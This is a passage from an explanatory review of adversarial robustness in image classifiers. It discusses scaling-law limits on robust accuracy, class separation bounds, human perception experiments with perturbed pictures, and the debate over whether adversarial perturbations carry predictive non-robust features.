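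$$L(N, D) = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where N is the number of parameters in the model and D the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The last term never does.

A straight line, also fitted to the trained models, converts the loss L into accuracy under attack: 1.2575 − 0.7496L. For a model with 316 million parameters trained on 100 million perfect pictures, the first two terms of the loss are about 0.06 and 0.14. Adding the constant term, 0.48, gives a loss of 0.68 and a predicted accuracy of about 74%. With an unlimited model and unlimited data, only the constant remains, and the predicted accuracy is 89.8%. Even approaching the human level would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations or, by the paper's estimate, about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available.

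The predicted limit of 89.8% is close to the estimated human accuracy of 90.46%, and Bartoldson and colleagues present the two as supporting each other. I would be cautious about any extrapolation from models near 74% to a limit near 90%, and the details here give more reason for caution.

The straight line is based on models whose accuracy was well below 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a second formula to a wider range of training data. Its constant is 0.52 instead of 0.48, and the same conversion then gives a limit of about 87%. The human figure depends on the untested assumption about the other 7,371 pictures, and because both estimates are rough, they could agree by chance.

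The explanation is also incomplete, because invalid pictures don't by themselves make a score of 100% impossible. They limit models that classify pictures as people do. But the benchmark keeps the original labels, so a model that called every picture within 8/255 of a horse a "horse" would be scored as correct on the deceptive pictures too.

### Distances between the classes

The main evidence on the other side comes from Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, who measured how close pictures of different classes come to each other. If two pictures are more than 2ε apart, their norm balls don't overlap, and no perturbed picture can belong to both. They searched for the closest pair with different labels, both within the training set and between the test and training sets. Besides MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used SVHN, a set of photographed house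 numbers, and a nine-class selection from ImageNet. All distances are ℓ∞:

| Dataset | ε they used | 2ε | Closest pair in training set | Closest test–training pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, nine classes | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

They first set aside a few pictures. SVHN contained one picture twice with different labels, and one very noisy picture. The ImageNet selection had three such duplicates and two noisy pictures.

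Their bounds for MNIST and ImageNet are only about a third of the usual ones, but the conclusion also holds at the usual bounds. For MNIST at ε = 0.3, 2ε is 0.6, still less than 0.737. For ImageNet at ε = 4/255, 2ε is about 0.031, far less than 0.180.

Yang and colleagues use this separation to derive a classifier that is both accurate and robust. It measures the distance from a picture to the nearest member of each class and assigns the picture to the closest class. Suppose that every possible CIFAR-10 picture of one class is at least 0.212 from every picture of another. A picture of a cat perturbed by 0.031 is then at most 0.031 from the cat class and at least 0.181 from every other class, so the classifier still labels it a cat. The same reasoning works for any perturbation up to half the distance between the classes.

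The proof concerns all the pictures that the data distribution could produce, while the measurements cover only those in the dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that close pairs must be rare, since none turned up in the test sets. They also showed that ordinary networks can represent such a classifier. When they trained networks on the test pictures as well, accuracy under attack reached 99.98% on MNIST and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. Training on test pictures is not a way to build a useful model, but the result confirms that networks can exceed the limit near 90%, which applies to what current methods can learn from other pictures.

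Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculated the lowest error that any classifier could achieve under attack. If a "3" and a "7" are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker can perturb both into the same picture, so any classifier must get at least one of them wrong. The calculation pairs off as many such pictures as possible, using each only once. With 2,000 pictures per class and 400 pairs, every classifier must make at least 400 errors on the 4,000 pictures, or 10%. The title refers to optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty for a move is 0 if the two pictures are close enough to be confused, and 1 otherwise.

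Bhagoji and colleagues applied this to two classes from each dataset, "3" and "7" in MNIST and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They found the classes so well separated under the ℓ∞ norm that the bounds were uninformative, so they concentrated on ℓ2. Under ℓ2, robust training stopped working at perturbations of 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. Up to those sizes, the trained networks made more errors than the calculated minimum, and the gap grew with perturbation size, especially on CIFAR-10. Class overlap in the data therefore explains only part of the networks' errors. The calculated minimum could rise with more data, because a larger sample would contain more close pairs.

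### Why separated pictures don't guarantee a constant class

Both calculations assume that the original picture's label is correct everywhere in the ball around it. They show that the copied labels don't contradict each other, not that they are correct.

MNIST's classes are separated at 0.3, yet people read between 14% and 26% of the altered digits as different digits at that bound. For example, a "1" and a "7" might differ only in the bar at the top, which is 0 in the "1" and 1 in the "7", so the distance between them is 1. Adding the bar to the "1" at a brightness of 0.3 produces a picture that is 0.3 from the "1" and 0.7 from the "7", so the classifier in the proof labels it "1". If most people see a faint but complete "7", both the classifier and the copied label are wrong. Measuring distances in the dataset would not reveal this, because the dataset contains no sevens with faint bars.

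The MNIST classes are well separated partly because the pictures were made with nearly all pixels close to 0 or 1, so two digits that differ in a single stroke are almost as far apart as the ℓ∞ norm allows. Photographs can also easily be far apart in this norm. Two CIFAR-10 pictures are 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 brightness levels, and two photographs of the same horse could easily differ by that much. Labels account for some of the distance, since Yang and colleagues found the classes closer together after assigning labels at random. But finding no close pair among tens of thousands of pictures is weak evidence about the far larger number of pictures that the balls contain.

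*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* gives a shorter argument, based on human vision, that accurate and robust classifiers exist. It argues that people supply the correct labels and that their perception is "unaffected by small perturbations of its input".

The premise in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) is reasonable for very small perturbations, but the labelling studies test whether it holds at particular bounds. It fails for a substantial minority of MNIST digits at 0.3, and seems to fail for a few per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255.

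The distance measurements show that adversarial training at the usual ℓ∞ bounds hardly ever requires two different labels for the same image. Any false labels it imposes must therefore be on images outside the dataset.

### ImageNet, and what holds at each bound

The evidence for ImageNet is much weaker. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Co and colleagues in which an ℓ∞ perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain print. Both are ImageNet classes, and random noise of the same size means nothing to people. But 16/255 is four times the customary bound, and one example doesn't show how often this happens. Bartoldson and colleagues say ImageNet needs further study. A convincing test would show pictures attacked at 4/255 to raters from outside the research team, include pictures where the attack didn't change the model's answer, and let raters reply that they see none of the classes.

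| Dataset and bound | Effect on the class | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ0, about 25 pixels | Changes for about half of the digits | 40 raters, 100 digits |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ of 0.3 | Changes for at least 14% to 26% | 40 raters; the rate is rough |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ of 0.4 | Changes for most digits when a person edits them | 40 raters, 50 digits |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | Changes for about 3%; another 4% become unrecognisable | Three raters from the research team, one model |
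| ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 4/255 | Unknown | One example at four times the bound |

A model that keeps its answer constant within 0.3 of every MNIST digit must therefore misclassify some image within that distance of at least one digit in seven. On CIFAR-10, the figure is about one picture in 35, if three people's judgements are correct.

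## Do perturbations influence human judgement?

Most perturbations within the usual bounds don't change the class of a photograph, but they could still influence people's judgement, for instance by making a cat's fur look slightly dog-like. That would show that the perturbation contains something both people and networks respond to.

The influence is hard to measure because people recognise ordinary photographs so reliably that a faint signal hardly ever changes their answer. Researchers have therefore made the task harder by shortening the viewing time, leaving the right answer off the list of choices, or asking people to choose between two nearly identical versions of a picture. These changes make small effects measurable, but it is less clear how the results apply to ordinary vision.

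### Brief exposure

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed pictures to 38 people for 63 milliseconds each. Ten random black-and-white patterns followed each picture to limit the time people had to process it. The participants pressed one of two buttons to classify the picture as a cat or dog, a spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage, depending on the session.

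To make the perturbations, the researchers attacked ten ImageNet networks at once, because a perturbation that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They gave each network an input filter that blurs a picture as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel could change by up to 32 brightness levels, eight times the usual ImageNet bound.

As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped version has the same size and much the same texture, but its parts no longer line up with those of the picture. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the upright attacks on the same networks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

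People made more mistakes when the perturbations were upright than when they were flipped. This was true of 22 of 35 participants on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the error rate in the same data rose by between 4 and 9 percentage points.

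The upright perturbation might cause more errors only because it covers a useful part of the image, such as a dog's muzzle, while the flipped one covers the grass. A second test by Elsayed and colleagues is less open to this objection. They perturbed a picture of something else, such as an airplane, towards "dog" with a bound of 40 levels, and made people choose between "cat" and "dog". Hiding parts of an airplane gives people no reason to prefer "dog", yet they chose the targeted class more than half the time in all three groups. The test shows that the perturbation pushes people towards the targeted class, but not that anyone saw a dog, since both available answers were wrong.

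Elsayed and colleagues believed that they had fooled people rather than changed the true class, because the perturbed pictures generally looked unchanged to anyone with time to study them. A later test by Veerabadran and colleagues makes this less clear. Fifty people with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still mislabelled 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The difference of 4.6 points is within the range found with brief exposure. With perturbations of 32 brightness levels, it is plausible either that they hid something important, as Veerabadran and colleagues suggest, or that they made a few pictures truly ambiguous.

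### Guessing the network's answer

Zhou and Firestone (*Humans can decipher adversarial images*, 2019) tested whether people can guess which wrong label a network gave to a picture. Five of their eight experiments used *fooling images*, abstract patterns or coloured static that a network confidently labels as an object such as a bagel or a robin. The other three used altered digits, photographs and computer-drawn objects. About 1,800 people took part, and the great majority guessed the network's label more often than chance.

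Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the same data and calculated how often people and networks agreed. The two ways of counting give very different impressions:

| Pictures and choices | Agreement expected by chance | People who beat chance (Zhou and Firestone) | Average agreement (Dujmović and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
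| Abstract patterns, two labels | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| Abstract patterns, 48 labels | 2% | 88% | 10% |
| Perturbed digits, nine choices | 11% | 89% | 16% |
| Photographs with a perturbed corner, two labels | 50% | 87% | 73% |
| Computer-drawn objects with an altered texture, two labels | 50% | 83% | 60% |

In the experiment with 48 labels, each person saw 48 patterns, so someone who clicked at random would match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 45% of people clicking at random would pass this test. None of the 335 people who took part in the two versions of the experiment agreed with the network on as many as half of the patterns.

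They then tested whether the remaining agreement depended on the other labels people could choose. A network had labelled one pattern, a glowing orange curve, as "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. Across ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the other three labels were drawn at random from the rest of the set. When the alternatives also suited the pattern, such as "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", agreement fell to 28.5%, compared with 25% expected by chance.

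The researchers picked the competing labels by eye for their resemblance to the patterns, so some fall was to be expected. But people would recognise a volcano in a clear photograph of one whatever the alternatives were. The orange curve has something in common with both volcanoes and lighters. Zhou and Firestone similarly note that a cloud can look *like* a dog without looking as if it *is* a dog. A network that must pick one of a thousand labels has no separate outputs for these two cases.

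Of these pictures, the perturbed digits are closest to the perturbations in dispute, and they produced the weakest agreement. The attack changed up to 14% of the pixels, or about 110. The class-changing perturbations of Jacobsen and Tramèr's group needed a median of only 25 pixels, so the number of changed pixels matters less than their location.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that their result would extend to the faintest perturbations, such as a well-known one that made a network label a panda "gibbon". They suggested that limits of the eye might explain this, since such a change can be too small to alter any pixel on a screen. Dujmović and colleagues reply that poor eyesight can't be the main difference between people and networks, because networks also make mistakes when colour or pose changes in ways that people see clearly but ignore.

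### Choosing between two versions of a picture

Veerabadran and colleagues tested much smaller perturbations and gave people as long as they liked. Each participant saw two versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class. Both versions showed the same object, so the object itself gave no reason to prefer either. Three groups of about 390 people did slightly different tasks. With cats as the example, these were:

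| Participants | First version | Second version | How far choices of the predicted version exceeded 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat, perturbed to be more cat-like to the networks | The same cat, perturbed to be less cat-like | 3 to 5 points |
| 396 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same object with that perturbation flipped left to right | 5 to 7 points |
| 389 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same object, perturbed towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

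The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, averaged over four classes or pairs of classes and over perturbation bounds of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness levels. The usual bound for ImageNet is 4 levels.

Each task rules out an explanation that another leaves open. In the first, a perturbation might make a cat look more cat-like simply by sharpening the picture. In the second, the flipped perturbation has the same strength and texture as the unflipped one, so neither property can explain people's preference. However, people found the unflipped version more distorted and might have picked the odder picture whatever the question, though a separate control experiment indicated that they had not. The third task tests this more directly because people answered both questions about the same kind of pair. They tended to choose one version when asked which was more cat-like and the other when asked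 which was more truck-like.

The effect was small at every bound but grew with the size of the perturbation. At a bound of 2 levels, people in the third task chose the predicted version 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Pictures that biased this network more also tended to bias people more, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.29).

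These perturbations were also more likely to affect people than those from a typical benchmark attack, because the researchers computed them on six networks together and made them work when the picture was rotated, moved or resized. Perturbations computed on a single network without these requirements might not bias people at all.

### Why "more cat-like" does not mean "a cat"

Some participants had to say which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. They could answer consistently without seeing a cat in either picture, just as someone can say which of two dark greys is closer to white.

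A simple model shows how a perturbation can affect which of two pictures people choose as more cat-like but almost never make them see a cat. Suppose each glance at a picture gives an impression of how cat-like it is, a number that varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. For an omelette the average is 0, and the viewer sees a cat only if the number exceeds 4. If a perturbation raises the average to 0.21, the viewer will choose the perturbed omelette over an unperturbed one about 56% of the time, roughly the bias in the experiments. But the chance of seeing a cat in it rises only from about 3 in 100,000 to about 8 in 100,000.

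Participants also made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues showed them single perturbed pictures and asked what they were, even at 16 levels. So the experiments give no reason to think that copied labels are false at these bounds. Even if the true class is defined as the whole distribution of people's answers, the perturbations hardly changed that distribution.

These results do count against the idea that perturbations are pure noise to people. To imitate a person best, a network would keep its answer when shown a perturbation but become very slightly less confident in it. Standard networks respond far too strongly. Adversarial training penalises even a small loss of confidence in the original label, so in principle it pushes networks to be slightly less sensitive than people, but this error is tiny compared with that of standard networks.

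How much a perturbation affects people also depends on the network that produced it. In an experiment with 396 people and a bound of 16 levels, Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from convolutional networks, which combine information from small local patches of a picture, with perturbations from self-attention networks, which can relate any part of a picture to any other. People more often chose the self-attention version as closer to the target class. The self-attention perturbations contained more edges, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the difference in edge strength.

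### Perturbations made with robust networks

The effects are far larger when the perturbations come from an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used a standard ResNet-50, a common image network, and three robust versions trained with ℓ2 bounds of 1, 3 and 10. They attacked each version with PGD on ImageNet pictures of animals, either to move the network's answer away from the original class or to move it to a chosen class.

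In all, 119 people took part. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no pattern afterwards to interrupt them, and then picked one of nine classes, such as "dog", "frog" or "crab". At an ℓ2 size of 30, perturbations from the network trained with a bound of 3 had these effects:

- About 90% of people's answers no longer named the original class.
- When the attack aimed at a chosen class, people named that class 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 11%.

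Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had almost no effect on people. Blending the picture with a photograph from the chosen class, within the size limit of 30, also had almost no effect. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result doesn't depend on an unusually short glimpse.

These effects were much larger than those Elsayed and colleagues found, but not because the perturbations were larger. An ℓ2 size of 30 corresponds to a root mean square change of about 20 brightness levels, while Elsayed and colleagues let every colour value change by up to 32. The main difference is that robust networks produce perturbations with recognisable animal features, while those from standard networks look to people mostly like texture or noise.

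But 30 is very large by the standards of robustness benchmarks. It is ten times the bound used to train the network, and about five times the largest ℓ2 size allowed by the customary ImageNet bound of 4/255. It is also nearly a quarter of 130, the typical distance between two ImageNet pictures. Gaziv and colleagues call this perturbation small because random noise of the same size doesn't disturb people's recognition of objects. That standard is reasonable for a study of vision, but their results don't show that people's answers change at the bounds researchers use to compare models.

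The comparison suggests that people are less sensitive to perturbations than networks are. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to disrupt people's answers as often as those of a second robust network, trained the same way from a different random start. At some perturbation sizes, therefore, a robust network often changes its answer while people mostly don't.

At a size of 30, it may be wrong to say that the perturbation fooled people. In a published example, the attack turns a picture of a dog into each of the eight other kinds of animal. If a viewer sees a clear crab and answers "crab", the answer is correct by the standard of a human panel, and the copied label "dog" is false. Gaziv and colleagues don't say how many pictures changed class in this sense. An average of 60% is below the 70% agreement that Tramèr and colleagues required, but the average probably combines convincing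 pictures of the new animal with unreadable ones. Some pictures had only two raters, too few for a panel. Because people had to choose one of nine animals, the 90% figure may include pictures in which they recognised nothing.

Gaziv and colleagues also show that perturbations made with a robust network can steer people's answers from very different starting images. People named the chosen class 55% of the time when the starting images were photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time when they were random noise. This suggests that class-changing perturbations are not rare and do not require a careful artist, at least at sizes well above those used in the benchmarks.

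### Making pictures easier to recognise

If perturbations can push people away from the correct class, they should also be able to push people towards it. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) perturbed animal pictures to increase a robust network's score for the correct class. They showed 62 people pictures for 17 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among 16 kinds of animal. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original pictures to 84% on pictures with perturbations of ℓ2 size 20. Three ordinary enhancement methods, which adjust things like lighting and contrast, changed the pictures more but had no significant effect on accuracy.

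They also used such perturbations to teach people unfamiliar classes: four species of moth, or four kinds of skin lesion. The perturbations started at an ℓ2 size of 8, halved after each block of 16 training pictures, and were gone by the last two blocks. One group also began with pictures that the network rated as easy. Everyone then took a test on new, unaltered pictures:

| Training | Moths | Skin lesions |
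|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced pictures | 58% | 45% |
| Easy pictures first, without enhancement | 49% | 44% |
| Enhanced, with easy pictures first | 60% | 47% |

Chance accuracy was 25% in both the moth and skin lesion tasks. Talbot and colleagues report that the margin above chance increased by 33% to 72% across these tasks and a third one with images of colon tissue. Those increases combine the effects of enhancing the images and selecting easy ones. Enhancement alone added 11 percentage points for moths and 7 for skin lesions.

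The pictures used to test learning contained no perturbations, so people must have learned something from the enhanced pictures that also helped them with ordinary ones. In one moth species, for instance, enhancement enlarged the distinctive spots on the wings. Most of the perturbations used in training were smaller than the ℓ2 size of about 6 that the usual ImageNet bound allows.

But a perturbation can be a useful hint during training without changing the image's class. The enhanced moth was still the same species, and the perturbation may have helped mainly by drawing attention to the right part of the wing. Enhancement can also mislead. Strongly enhanced pictures of harmless moles tended to look like smooth, uniform blobs, which exaggerated a real difference from melanoma but hid how varied harmless moles are.

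### Effects on neurons in monkeys

Experiments on macaques show that faint perturbations can have large effects on the visual system. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that recognises objects. On the first day, they measured the responses of about ten recording sites to natural pictures. Overnight, they fitted a network model to those responses and used it to design perturbations that would raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at the others. On the second day, they showed the monkeys the perturbed pictures.

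The results come from six such experiments in three monkeys. At one site, responses to the original pictures ranged from 54 to 294 spikes per second. Perturbations aimed at that site raised the average response to 514, although the researchers could barely see the changes to the pictures. Activity at the other sites changed much less.

The monkeys didn't report what they saw, so a large response at a few sites doesn't show that they perceived a different class. Recognition depends on very many neurons, and the rest may have continued to signal the original object. An earlier experiment by Yuan and colleagues did measure behaviour. As Veerabadran and colleagues describe it, they fitted a network to face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter pictures towards a chosen category. Both people and monkeys responded as the network predicted, but the alterations were clearly visible,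 so a viewer could have guessed the intended answer.

Together, the monkey studies make it unlikely that the eye filters out every small perturbation before it reaches the parts of the brain that recognise objects. If it doesn't, people's stable answers must depend at least partly on later stages of visual processing, which combine many signals.

### Where robust networks and people part ways

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether robust networks' success at moving people's judgements means that they classify pictures much as people do. For the test, they took four ImageNet models, all adversarially trained with the usual bound of 4/255, and searched for pictures that one model would confidently put in one class and a second model in another, such as "lion" and "race car".

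The search used pictures from an image generator instead of photographs. An algorithm adjusted the generator's input until the two models disagreed strongly. This gave 1,008 pictures, all with object-like forms, though some were hard to describe. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each picture. They chose between the two models' answers with no time limit.

Each of the four models matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the pictures designed around it. The majority answer of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the models matched their answer about half the time.

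Each of the four models agreed with people about 50% of the time, so none was noticeably closer to people than the others. The average across the models had to be 50%, because people chose between two answers, one from each of two models, and every choice therefore agreed with exactly one model. But individual models could have scored differently. If one had classified the pictures as people do, it would have scored about 87%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%.

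Models that had no part in making the pictures give a fairer measure of the general gap between models and people. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust models, which matched people 61% to 73% of the time, averaging 67.3%. Two people agreed with each other on 81.3% of the same pictures. Models with higher robust accuracy were not reliably closer to people. The pictures were selected because robust models disagree about them, so the gap on ordinary photographs could be much smaller.

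The experiment doesn't test the effect of small perturbations on people, because its pictures were not versions of any photograph. They had no original label and weren't confined to a norm ball. As Reznik and colleagues point out, adversarial training doesn't directly specify where the boundary between two classes should lie so far from the training pictures. The experiment also doesn't show that adversarial training makes networks less like people, because it included no standard models. Golan and colleagues, whom Reznik and colleagues cite, had earlier compared standard and robust models on MNIST and CIFAR-10. When the two kinds of model disagreed about a picture, people tended to agree with the robust one.

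These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. A perturbation designed to change one robust network's classification can rely on features that people also use, such as a claw or a beak, or on quirks of that network. People followed the attack 60% of the time, so the shared features must often have been strong. Reznik and colleagues required a second robust network to classify the picture differently from the first, which favours perturbations that rely on the first network's quirks.

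A robust network is therefore a poor substitute for a human panel. A perturbed picture may not have changed class just because the network has changed its answer, so any new labels the network supplies inside the norm ball need to be checked. In the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people could still recognise the original class in most of the pictures that fooled the robust model.

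## Do perturbations carry information that predicts the class?

A pattern that people can't see may still predict the class of a picture, as the imaginary camera stripe did. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that real datasets contain many such patterns and that standard networks rely on them. On this view, a perturbation that changes a network's answer from "dog" to "cat" works because it adds faint patterns that predict cats. The rival view is that the perturbation works because of accidents in how the network represents pictures, and that it contains no patterns that predict cats.

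### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the dataset. A score for how furry a picture looks would be one example. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the class:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

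It is *robustly useful*, or simply robust, if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the bound:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature is *non-robust* if the worst-case average falls below zero.

Suppose that dogs (+1) and cats (−1) are equally common, and that the stripe appears in 90% of dog pictures and 10% of cat pictures. Let f be +1 when the stripe is present and −1 when it is absent. Then y · f is +1 for 90% of pictures and −1 for the rest, so its average is 0.8. An attacker who can change every pixel by one brightness level can add the stripe to every cat and remove it from every dog, which lowers the average to −1. If a measure of snout length also has an average of 0.8, but the attacker can lower that average by only 0.3, its worst-case average is 0.5 and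 the measure is robust.

Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the bound on the perturbation. A stripe three levels deep would survive perturbations of one level but not eight.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a loophole in the definition. A feature could be the sum of the snout measure and the value of a single pixel that varies at random. This sum would still correlate with "dog" because of the snout, and an attacker could reverse it by changing the pixel. It would count as a useful, non-robust feature even though the perturbation contained no information about dogs, so the definition alone can't show that perturbations are informative.

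### Training on wrongly labelled pictures

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on pictures in which only the perturbation matched the label. With a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog, the procedure was:

1. Train a standard network on the ordinary training set.
2. Choose a class at random, say "cat", and use PGD to perturb the dog until the network answers "cat". The perturbation has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5, or about 2.3 brightness levels per colour value, so people still see a dog.
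3. Label the perturbed dog "cat", and treat every other training picture in the same way.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures alone.
5. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

In a second version, they replaced the random choice with a fixed rule that moved each class to the next one in the list. Every bird became a "cat" and every cat a "deer". They also repeated the experiment on a selection from ImageNet with nine broad classes. The new networks scored as follows on ordinary test pictures:

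| Training set | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, labels moved by one class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet figures are harder to judge because 118 of the 203 original classes in the selection are dog breeds. If the test set had the same mix, a model that always answered "dog" would score about 58%.

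Robust features could explain some of the accuracy with random labels. A perturbation towards "cat" might make a dog's ears slightly more pointed, and a network could learn from many such changes to look for pointed ears. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) introduced a way to measure this effect. According to Ilyas and colleagues, it accounts for only a small amount of the accuracy.

The fixed rule is a stricter control because the visible shapes predict the wrong answer. A network that learned only from shape would label every ordinary bird a cat and score close to zero. The new network labeled 43.7% of ordinary pictures correctly and gave 16.2% the label shifted by one class, so shape had some influence, but less than the perturbations did.

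Ilyas and colleagues also made the perturbations with a robust network instead of a standard one. Perturbations of this size rarely changed the robust network's answer, so they should contain few strong non-robust features. Under the fixed rule, a network trained on the perturbed pictures labelled only 5.8% of ordinary pictures correctly and gave 65.5% the correct label shifted by one class. A network trained with random labels scored 25.2%, well above chance. Leakage from robust features is a plausible reason and may also explain some of the 63.3%, but it can't explain the 43.7%.

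They also tried to remove non-robust features from the data. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted it until its activations in a robust network's last hidden layer matched those of the training picture. Ordinary training on the adjusted pictures produced a network with 21.85% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, compared with 0% for ordinary training on the original pictures and 70.9% for adversarial training. The features in the training data therefore affect robustness, but filtering them this way gave less than a third of the robust accuracy that adversarial training did.

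### What the new network learns

A linear classifier shows how a network can learn from perturbations so faint. Let the old classifier answer +1 or −1 according to the sign of w · x. The most effective perturbation of ℓ2 size ε towards label t is εt w/‖w‖, a faint copy of the classifier's own weights. Now build a new classifier v by adding up all N perturbed pictures, each multiplied by its new label:

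$$v = \sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i\Big(x_i + \varepsilon\, t_i \frac{w}{\|w\|}\Big) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} t_i x_i + N\varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

The labels are random, so the pictures in the remaining sum largely cancel, and the sum's length grows only with √N. The copies of w all point the same way, so their total grows with N. For 50,000 pictures of length 14 and ε = 0.5, the pictures add up to a length of about 3,100 and the copies of w to 25,000, so the new classifier is nearly the same as the old one.

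*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer, perturbations can contain enough information about the classes for a new network to learn from them and generalise, even when they change only a few pixels. Outside certain regions, the new network's decisions match those of a network trained on ordinary data. The proof assumes that the training pictures, treated as lists of numbers, are all at right angles to each other, but real photographs are much more alike than this assumption allows.

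This makes the experiment look like distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Ilyas and colleagues answered that objection in their response to *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, a published comment on their paper. The new network can have a different architecture from the old one, so it isn't copying weights. They agree that it may be copying features, but say this is what they hypothesized. Copying features that were useless on ordinary pictures would not produce a useful network.

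The experiment shows that perturbations contain some information that predicts the class, but it doesn't show that this information is why they fool the classifier. In the linear example, the new classifier copies everything the old one relied on. Suppose w combines a direction that predicts the class with a quirk that doesn't. The new classifier would copy both, and the predictive direction would make it do well on ordinary pictures, even if the quirk were mostly responsible for fooling the old classifier.

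Perturbations can also fool a network without carrying information that predicts the class. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others. According to Ilyas and colleagues, training on these perturbations did not produce a good classifier. They accept that such perturbations exist and exploit something other than non-robust features. Nakkiran had to construct them deliberately, so they don't show how much ordinary attacks depend on quirks of the network.

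Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the pictures with labels moved by one class. The architectures that learned most from those pictures were also fooled most often by the original network's perturbations. This is some evidence that perturbations transfer between networks through shared predictive features, though five architectures are a small sample.

### Learning without labels

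If non-robust features are part of what cats and dogs look like, we might expect other ways of learning to find them too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this with three methods that learn from pictures without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to represent two altered copies of a picture similarly, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove added noise.

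Li and colleagues did not use the relabelled pictures. They made a robust and a non-robust version of each dataset by the method of matching hidden layers, using a robust network for one and a standard network for the other. After each method had learned from the pictures, they trained a simple linear classifier on its representations and tested it on ordinary pictures. They divided the accuracy by what the same method achieved when it learned from ordinary pictures. For Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratios include:

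| Learning method | Robust features only | Non-robust features only |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, with labels | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |

They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in the training pictures of one class. The comparison seems too strong. A network that learns a planted mark gains nothing on ordinary pictures, which don't contain it. The networks trained by Ilyas and colleagues did well on ordinary pictures, so those pictures must contain the patterns the networks had learned.

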